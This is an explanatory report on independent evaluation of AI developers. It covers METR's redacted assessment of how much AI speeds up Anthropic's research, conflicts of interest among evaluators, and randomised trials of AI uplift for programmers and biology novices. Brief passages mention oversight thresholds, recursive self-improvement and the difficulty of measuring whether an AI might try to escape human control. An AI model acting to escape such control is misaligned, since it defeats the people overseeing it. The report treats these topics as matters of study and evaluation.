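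METR could freely publish its most general conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states this at the top and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR also warns that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know they are relying on METR's judgement, but cannot check whether they would have interpreted the evidence the same way.

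This is still better than relying on the developer's word. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and other confidential data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought those models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and it was free to publish this disagreement. Someone who had read only the public report could not have made that criticism with the same authority.

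### Who pays, who chooses and who can refuse

METR runs on donations and takes no fees from developers, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but it accepts free use of their models. Anthropic wants evaluators that do not depend on it financially, yet it pays Accenture, the consultancy it chose in September as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic admitted in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, which gives Accenture a strong reason to keep the relationship going.

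Outside testers can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR cannot study an internal model unless a developer agrees, and a developer that dislikes one report can decline to take part in the next. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from redacting non-public information, they removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that they had not wanted to deter developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. The report's facts therefore deserve more weight than its tone.

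The choice of evaluator can bias the published evidence even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. A competent evaluator would find the ability 70% of the time if it exists, and never reports one that does not. If the company commits in advance to one evaluator who will publish whatever happens, a clean report lowers the chance to 7%. Now suppose the company quietly hires three such evaluators and publishes a single clean report if it gets one. If the ability exists and the evaluators' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them misses it is

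1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

The same clean report now lowers the forecaster's estimate only to 14%. Nobody has shown that a developer has done this, but rules that require a company's approval for publication, like those in Anthropic's lowest tier, make it possible. Forecasters should ask how many assessments a company commissioned as well as what the published ones found.

Evaluators may also share a developer's outlook. Clubic reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics consider METR too close to Anthropic because both have ties to the AI safety movement. These ties could make METR too trusting of Anthropic, or too ready to see danger in AI generally. METR's disagreement with Anthropic's August report is evidence that it isn't too trusting, but doesn't address whether it is too ready to see danger. Evaluators with different backgrounds would help with both problems,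 as long as the developer doesn't choose them all.

Goodfire has a more direct commercial connection to OpenAI. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi compares it to contract work.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence confidential. Publishing details of how a model can assist an attack may help attackers, and evaluators who work with several companies could carry trade secrets between them. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for accessing public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of the network that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes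 the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but regards both incidents as near misses.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's study on both safety and commercial grounds. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining what drives the speedup would give rivals a "roadmap" to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a strong argument for hiding research methods but a weaker one for hiding measurements of how fast progress is, although rivals can learn even from a measurement that a method is worth looking for. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so both its commercial interests and its safety concerns favored secrecy.

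Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to any reliance on confidential review at this stage. A financial auditor can check accounts against established rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An AI auditor's verdict is therefore largely a personal judgement, and other researchers cannot develop better methods if they never see the evidence. The objection is weaker when an evaluator only has to confirm a fact, such as whether the company ran a test as described.

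### Remedies and the law

Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to protect secrets without leaving all the decisions to the developer. A few members of the audit team would see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a redacted report, while the company's board and in some cases a regulator would get the full one. They also want standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. A new body would inspect the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects firms that audit companies listed in the United States.

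According to Reuters, other protections the companies have discussed include having employees observe evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. These could damage the assessments, because an employee is less likely to criticise the company with a colleague listening, and the ban would make it harder to repeat METR's four-company study. METR has proposed private interviews with staff. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for broad access, protection from retaliation and independent control of findings.

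Someone other than the company's management could also order the assessment. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the company's board, can demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the trust had not yet done so.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is legal authority. A bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave, while American AI companies admit evaluators voluntarily. In September 2026, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures. Trump called the one-page accord "morally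 binding", but it does not specify how the evaluations should work. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks, but does not require them to involve any.

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, and to demand access to the model and its source code. The Commission can use this power when the information a company has provided is not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026. Article 92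 lets the Commission open an investigation, but it does not give evaluators a permanent place inside the company.

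## An outside measurement of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. If this makes research much faster, a forecast that extrapolates past progress will predict that future capabilities arrive later than they actually do. People disagree about the size of this speedup, but several estimates now exist for Anthropic, from the company's own claims to a measurement by outsiders with access to internal data.

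The estimates measure different things and are easy to confuse. An employee might write code ten times as fast with AI and produce twice as much useful research, while the company's models improve only 50% faster. Coding is only part of research, and better models also need computing power.

### The February report and the staff survey

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Much of the evidence was unpublished. According to METR, it included internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the model.

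METR reviewed the report in May and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. It gave the survey little weight because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". People are also bad at judging their own speed-up. In an earlier METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR also objected that the argument overlooked a substantial speed-up before AI could do all the research itself.

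METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons not in the report. Its own tests after the model's release had suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in the key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

In a survey that METR (2026) published the same month, the estimated effect of AI depended on whether participants were asked about speed or value. The median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. A programmer who uses AI to build a chart in an hour instead of a day works much faster, but gains little value if the chart was hardly worth building.

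Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure in March 2026, when their median estimate was that AI had raised their output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to lose its AI tools and instead have every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including the thinking and the meetings. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

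### What eight times as much code implies

Records of what people produce avoid some of the problems of self-reports. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

In July, Kwa tried to work out what the figure implies for researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output. His simplest model is

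U = M^β

where U is the uplift, M is the increase in code output and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or 2.83. The model assumes that AI gives no help with anything except code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would be 3.22.

Kwa varied how well coding can substitute for planning and interpretation, and the estimated uplift barely changed. If the two kinds of work are strong complements, meaning that extra code is of little use without more planning and interpretation, researchers would shift their time away from coding as AI made it faster. For code output to rise eightfold anyway, AI would have to make coding about 23 times as fast, which would free so much time for other work that the uplift would still be 2.75. If the two are close substitutes, researchers would spend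 nearly all their time coding. A coding speed-up of 4.2 would then be enough to explain the extra code, and the uplift would be 3.07. The two estimates are close because the eightfold increase already reflects how researchers chose to divide their time.

The estimate depends more on what the new code is worth. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also write longer code for the same job. In METR's trial, programmers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task. Taking 1.83 as the central figure reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.

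Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the recent rise, because code per person went from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, when AI was already writing most of it. But staff may be producing code they would never have bothered to write by hand. At METR, people have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and some of his colleagues disagree.

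### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even an accurate figure for researchers would not give the speed-up of the company's progress, because experiments and training runs still have to wait for computing power. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

overall speed-up = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

Anthropic's estimates of AI's effect leave out gains from extra computing power, so the second term is 1. The formula then gives these results:

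| Researcher speed-up | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 |
| 2.83 (Kwa's simplest model) | 1.77 |
| 3.52 | 2 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey in March) | 2.14 |

In April, Anthropic said that AI was "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress. If Greenblatt's exponents are roughly right, Kwa's estimate is compatible with this, but the staff survey is not. The exponents are one researcher's estimate, and a smaller exponent for researchers would lower every figure in the right-hand column.

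Anthropic again put the speed-up below a factor of two in its August risk report. According to Benzinga (2026), the company was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had access to much better evidence. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. METR's list of what it saw, as quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), includes:

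- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers;
- historical data on computing power and on how efficiently Anthropic uses it;
- staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents;
- internal surveys, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously.

METR also conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

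METR could also compare the public version of the August risk report with the private one. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate, but readers could not tell whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97. KSL quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

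The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3, and some of the team disagreed with the central judgement. At multiples in this range, a milestone that was a year away at the old rate would take between four and nine months, if the new rate holds steady.

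METR's range is wider than the statistical interval because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Bot Mutiny and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) report how the result changes with the choice of models and method:

| Analysis | Growth after October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
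| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |

Much of the range in the last row comes from assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. This is an example of Lewis's objection that the size of a gain depends on the scale. According to Brinsa, most of METR's alternatives fit the data about equally well, so better statistics would not pick out the right one.

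### What the internal models added

Anyone looking only at released models could explain the scores in two ways. Anthropic's progress might have sped up permanently, or Claude Mythos Preview might have been a single jump, after which progress continued at the old rate.

A single jump and a lasting increase in the rate of progress are hard to tell apart. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an index used to rise by 10 points a year. If it jumps 6 points and then returns to the old rate, it gains 16 points in a year. If it starts rising by 19 points a year, it gains 19. After eight months, though, the gain is about 12.7 points in both cases. Only later models can show which explanation is right, and in October 2026 the public had not seen them.

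METR had scores for three newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Their scores continued the steeper trend, which made a single jump less plausible. Anthropic had estimated the speedup at 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR attributes its higher figure to the newer models.

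METR also knew when most Anthropic employees first got access to each model. These dates allow a fairer comparison than release dates, because a company can hold one model back for months and release another quickly. If release dates were used, a change in release policy could look like a change in the pace of research.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The index shows how fast the models improved, but not why. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, and that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that hiring, new data and a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but do not explain why it has lasted.

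Staff gave conflicting accounts. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff also said AI mostly helps people with their research. It cannot yet make very important contributions to the core of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

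The most dramatic figure comes from informal polls in the company's chat program and deserves the least weight. In October, employees responded with emoji, reporting on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because individual productivity gains don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

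Under Greenblatt's formula, a true twelvefold speed-up of research staff would make overall progress almost four times as fast, which is above METR's range. The rise in the self-reports could still be informative if people exaggerate by the same factor each time, but nobody has shown that they do.

AI's share of the increase matters because Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development much more closely. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raises the rate to 1.8 times the old rate, just below the threshold. If progress is three times as fast, the same share gives 2.6 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR, in a post that thezvi quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the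 threshold.

The calculation may also understate AI's contribution, because it compares the present with the past instead of with what Anthropic could do today without AI. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) points out that researchers find the easiest ideas first. Without AI, progress might by now have fallen below the old rate, and AI would have had to make up that loss in addition to producing any speedup over the old rate.

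### Why the figure could be too high or too low

METR's summary, which uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, gives reasons the estimates could be too high or too low. The figure for capabilities may be too high because the index concentrates on tasks with easily verified answers. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to a normal rate would look like acceleration.

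The lower estimate of 1.4 for models from all developers fits that explanation. If Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, some of the later rise is only a correction. But METR also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the 1.4 would be less relevant to the company's real progress.

There are also reasons for a higher figure. Some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and automating more research tasks could speed up research further. METR also saw signs that the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. The reasons for a lower figure mostly concern how the past year was measured, while continued automation matters more for the next year, so a forecaster could reasonably put last year's acceleration below 1.9 and still expect a higher figure for 2027.

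### Testing research judgement from outside

Anthropic said in April, in a system card that Kwa quotes, that the speed-up came mainly from engineering, not research judgement. The distinction matters for the bottleneck because a model that can also choose better experiments gets more out of the same computing power.

Outsiders could test this on public models without a company's internal data. They could give models and human experts the same research problems and computing budget, then compare how far each gets. A good result for the models would make a large contribution from AI more plausible, but it could not confirm METR's 80%, because choosing experiments is only one part of how a company improves its models.

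### How far to move on hidden evidence

Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping rivals. He also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and where it stands relative to its safety policy. The most useful addition for forecasters would be a range for AI's share of the acceleration, with an explanation of how it was estimated.

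Midway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny also reports that one member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

Hidden evidence should still count for something. Suppose a forecaster's best guess before the assessment was 1.5, with a range of 1 to 2.3. METR's best guess is 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3. In proportion, the two ranges are about equally wide, so a forecaster who trusts METR's judgement as much as their own would settle on the geometric mean:

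√(1.5 × 2) ≈ 1.73

A more sceptical forecaster might treat METR's range as twice as wide on a logarithmic scale, which gives METR a quarter of the weight:

1.5^0.8 × 2^0.2 ≈ 1.59

Both calculations assume that the two estimates are independent. If the forecaster has already used Anthropic's published scores, which METR also used, the estimates are not independent and the forecast should move less.

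According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes its conclusion more persuasive. The difference between the two versions of the August report also supports that conclusion, because in that case the hidden evidence was less reassuring than the public statement.

Forecasters should count METR's assessment as one piece of evidence, however many people change their forecasts after reading it. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites METR's conclusion in support of a much earlier date for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also revised its dates. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi argues that the finding should have surprised nobody who had listened to the companies.

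Outsiders can test some of METR's conclusions sooner than others. If Anthropic releases the models behind the growth rate, others can run their own benchmarks on them. If the scores fall back towards the old trend, 1.9 was too high. METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. That conclusion should carry less weight in a forecast, as should the 80% attributed to AI, which new benchmark scores cannot confirm.

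## Randomised trials of how much AI helps people

A benchmark measures what an AI system does when it works on a task alone. Uplift, or how much AI helps people, also depends on which tasks they give it and how long they spend checking the results. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is a poor way to measure uplift, because keen users may already be better at their jobs, and they tend to give AI the tasks it is good at.

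In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool, or which tasks they may use it for. With enough people or tasks, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. The difference in their results is then an estimate of uplift. When the result is working time, researchers can express the effect as

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

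A value of −50% means that AI halves the time, and +100% means that it doubles it.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

The first trials with programmers found that AI made them more productive. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* describes one in which programmers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a standard exercise 56% faster. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three experiments with 4,867 developers inside companies, in which AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26%.

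Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, saw weaknesses in both designs. One had participants write a very basic web server, which is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of the model's training data. The other counted completed tasks, a risky measure because people with AI may simply split their work into smaller pieces.

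For its own trial, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, each meant to take two hours or less, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether to allow AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025. METR paid developers $150 an hour and recorded their screens.

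The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues had also described the trial in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them money for accurate predictions. The last column below applies each figure to a task that would take two hours without AI.

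| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | Two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 73 min |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 74 min |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 91 min |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 96 min |
| Measured result | +19% | 143 min |

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. For example, the developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. We therefore can't conclude much from the result about new projects or unfamiliar code. Becker and colleagues also said at the time that better models might speed up even these developers.

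The trial was also small. The tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and without a correction for this the estimated slowdown would have been 34% instead of 19%. The 246 tasks help to pin down the effect on the 16 participants, but 16 people is a small sample to generalise from.

### Felt and measured uplift

After the trial, the developers' estimate of AI's effect differed from the measured result by almost 40 percentage points. They knew roughly which tasks would take longer, since their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

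Nate Rush, a co-author of the trial, told IBM that the study does not really explain the gap (Davison, *Does AI really make coding faster?*). Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster, but this is a guess.

People sometimes underestimate their gains. In the Copilot trial, participants thought they had become about 35% more productive, but the measured speedup was 56%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). A forecaster therefore can't correct surveys by always subtracting 40 points.

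In METR's early-2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's trial was measuring a slowdown that same month, although it involved different people and measured time instead of value. METR looked closely at the seven survey respondents who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see the public results of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Respondents to Anthropic's staff polls may also have overstated theirs.

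Surveys still have some value because they are cheap and people may judge the direction of a change better than its size. But the trial is a strong reason not to use a self-reported multiplier in a forecast without adjusting it.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

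METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because of which developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to take part.

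For example, a developer might have ten tasks of equal length, where AI would save 10% of the time on six and 80% on the other four. The average saving is 38%. If the developer keeps the last four out of the trial to avoid doing them by hand, METR will measure a saving of 10%, even though it fairly randomises which of the remaining six tasks are done with AI.

Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was running, so nobody could say how long a single task had taken. Some never finished the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

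METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimate, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. An increase in the speedup is plausible, but the case for it rests partly on conversations with participants, and METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

One remedy is to compare people using different AI models, so that nobody has to work without AI. In a pilot published on 30 November 2026, METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains a model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

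This newest estimate measures one model against another, so it can't be compared with the 19% slowdown, and it covers a single task whose result is easy to measure. If METR repeats the comparison with each new generation of models, forecasters will learn how fast uplift is improving, even though nobody knows the total uplift. They should not simply multiply the gains from each generation together, however, because a task that suits one generation may be trivial for the next.

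### A laboratory trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

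Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. Everyone attempted five tasks with low-risk materials and almost no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Before the trial began, the researchers registered success at all three core tasks as their main measure.

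Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

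The individual tasks are more informative because more people completed them. The AI group did better on four of the five, most clearly on one where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In an analysis of all five tasks combined, which they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that the help was probably modest and that the data likely rule out an average effect above about 2.6 times.

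By contrast, an experiment in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions from about 5% to more than 17%.

The laboratory result surprised most forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts from 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it.

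### What a null result can rule out

Hong and colleagues' main result showed no statistically significant difference. How far this should lower a forecast depends on the trial's power, the chance that it would have found a significant difference if an effect of a given size existed.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But so few people succeeded that the trial had much less power. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

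Suppose that, before the trial, a forecaster thought it equally likely that AI doubles the odds and that it has no effect. If AI has no effect, a null result is very likely, say 95%. If AI doubles the odds, a null result still has a probability of 64%. After the null result, the probability of a doubling is

0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%

The same calculation for larger effects and higher power gives these results:

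| Effect that the forecaster thought 50% likely | Power | Probability after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the odds | 36% | 40% |
| AI triples the odds | 73% | 22% |
| AI nearly triples the odds, at the planned success rates | 90% | 10% |

The trial should therefore have changed the minds of people who expected a very large effect, but had little effect on the views of those who expected a moderate one. The median forecasts of 12% and 27% imply that AI multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so most forecasters had reason to revise their forecasts. The counts are slightly more informative than "not significant", because they show that the AI group did a little worse on the main measure. The results on individual tasks, however, favour AI.

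Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's result, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 did not change their answer. A small revision seems right, because the trial had low power and an outbreak depends on many other things. Another reason is that the trial measured AI's average effect on novices, while a forecast of deliberate misuse may depend on a few unusually able or persistent people.

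The same caution applies to METR's second developer trial. The confidence interval for returning developers includes both no effect and a one-third reduction in task time, so the result is too imprecise to show that AI makes no difference.

### Old models and inexperienced users

A trial with high statistical power can still mislead a forecaster if the models it tested are out of date. Luca Righetti, one of the biology trial's senior authors, writes in a note for METR (2026) that four new leading models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Righetti thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money.

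Righetti proposes that researchers run large trials about twice a year, rather than one for every model, and use them to check how to interpret quicker benchmarks. If a trial found a large effect, companies could tighten the safeguards on models already in use, but only on those they still control, not on those that anyone can download. Righetti also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards take months to develop.

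The age of the models seems to have mattered. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues re-examined the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice, including some consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only obstacle, and a new trial could find more uplift. Parry and colleagues' forecasters had expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, but they made that forecast before the reanalysis. The 2025 result is better evidence of how well novices do without AI than of how much current models help them.

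Trials also measure the users' skill with the tool. The novices in the biology trial had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Righetti suggests that trials may understate what a model can do in the world, because people take time to learn and other companies take months to build good tools around it. But in the biology trial, people who used AI more were not clearly more successful, and METR saw no clear improvement during the developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

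People may also gain an ability only while they have the tool. In a trial by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, 573 consultants did data-science tasks outside their expertise. Those with ChatGPT scored higher, but afterwards they were no better at answering technical questions without it. Forecasters who rely on this kind of uplift have to assume that people will keep their access.

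### From one person to an organisation

The developers in METR's trial worked on short tasks, and the trial counted only their own time, so it would have missed any extra work for the colleagues who reviewed their code. If AI saves a programmer five hours in a 40-hour week but colleagues spend three more hours checking the additional code, the team saves only two hours. A trial that counted only the programmer's time would show a saving of five hours, or 12.5%.

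Company records suggest that this drawback is real. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data that the software company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains had persisted by May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than the gains. Nobody assigned AI to these teams at random, so other changes may explain part of the pattern.

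*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google and Google DeepMind, surveyed more than 600 scientists. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a greater need to check results. The size of the time saving is less certain than the existence of the backlog, because the seven-hour figure is self-reported and was published by a company that sells AI.

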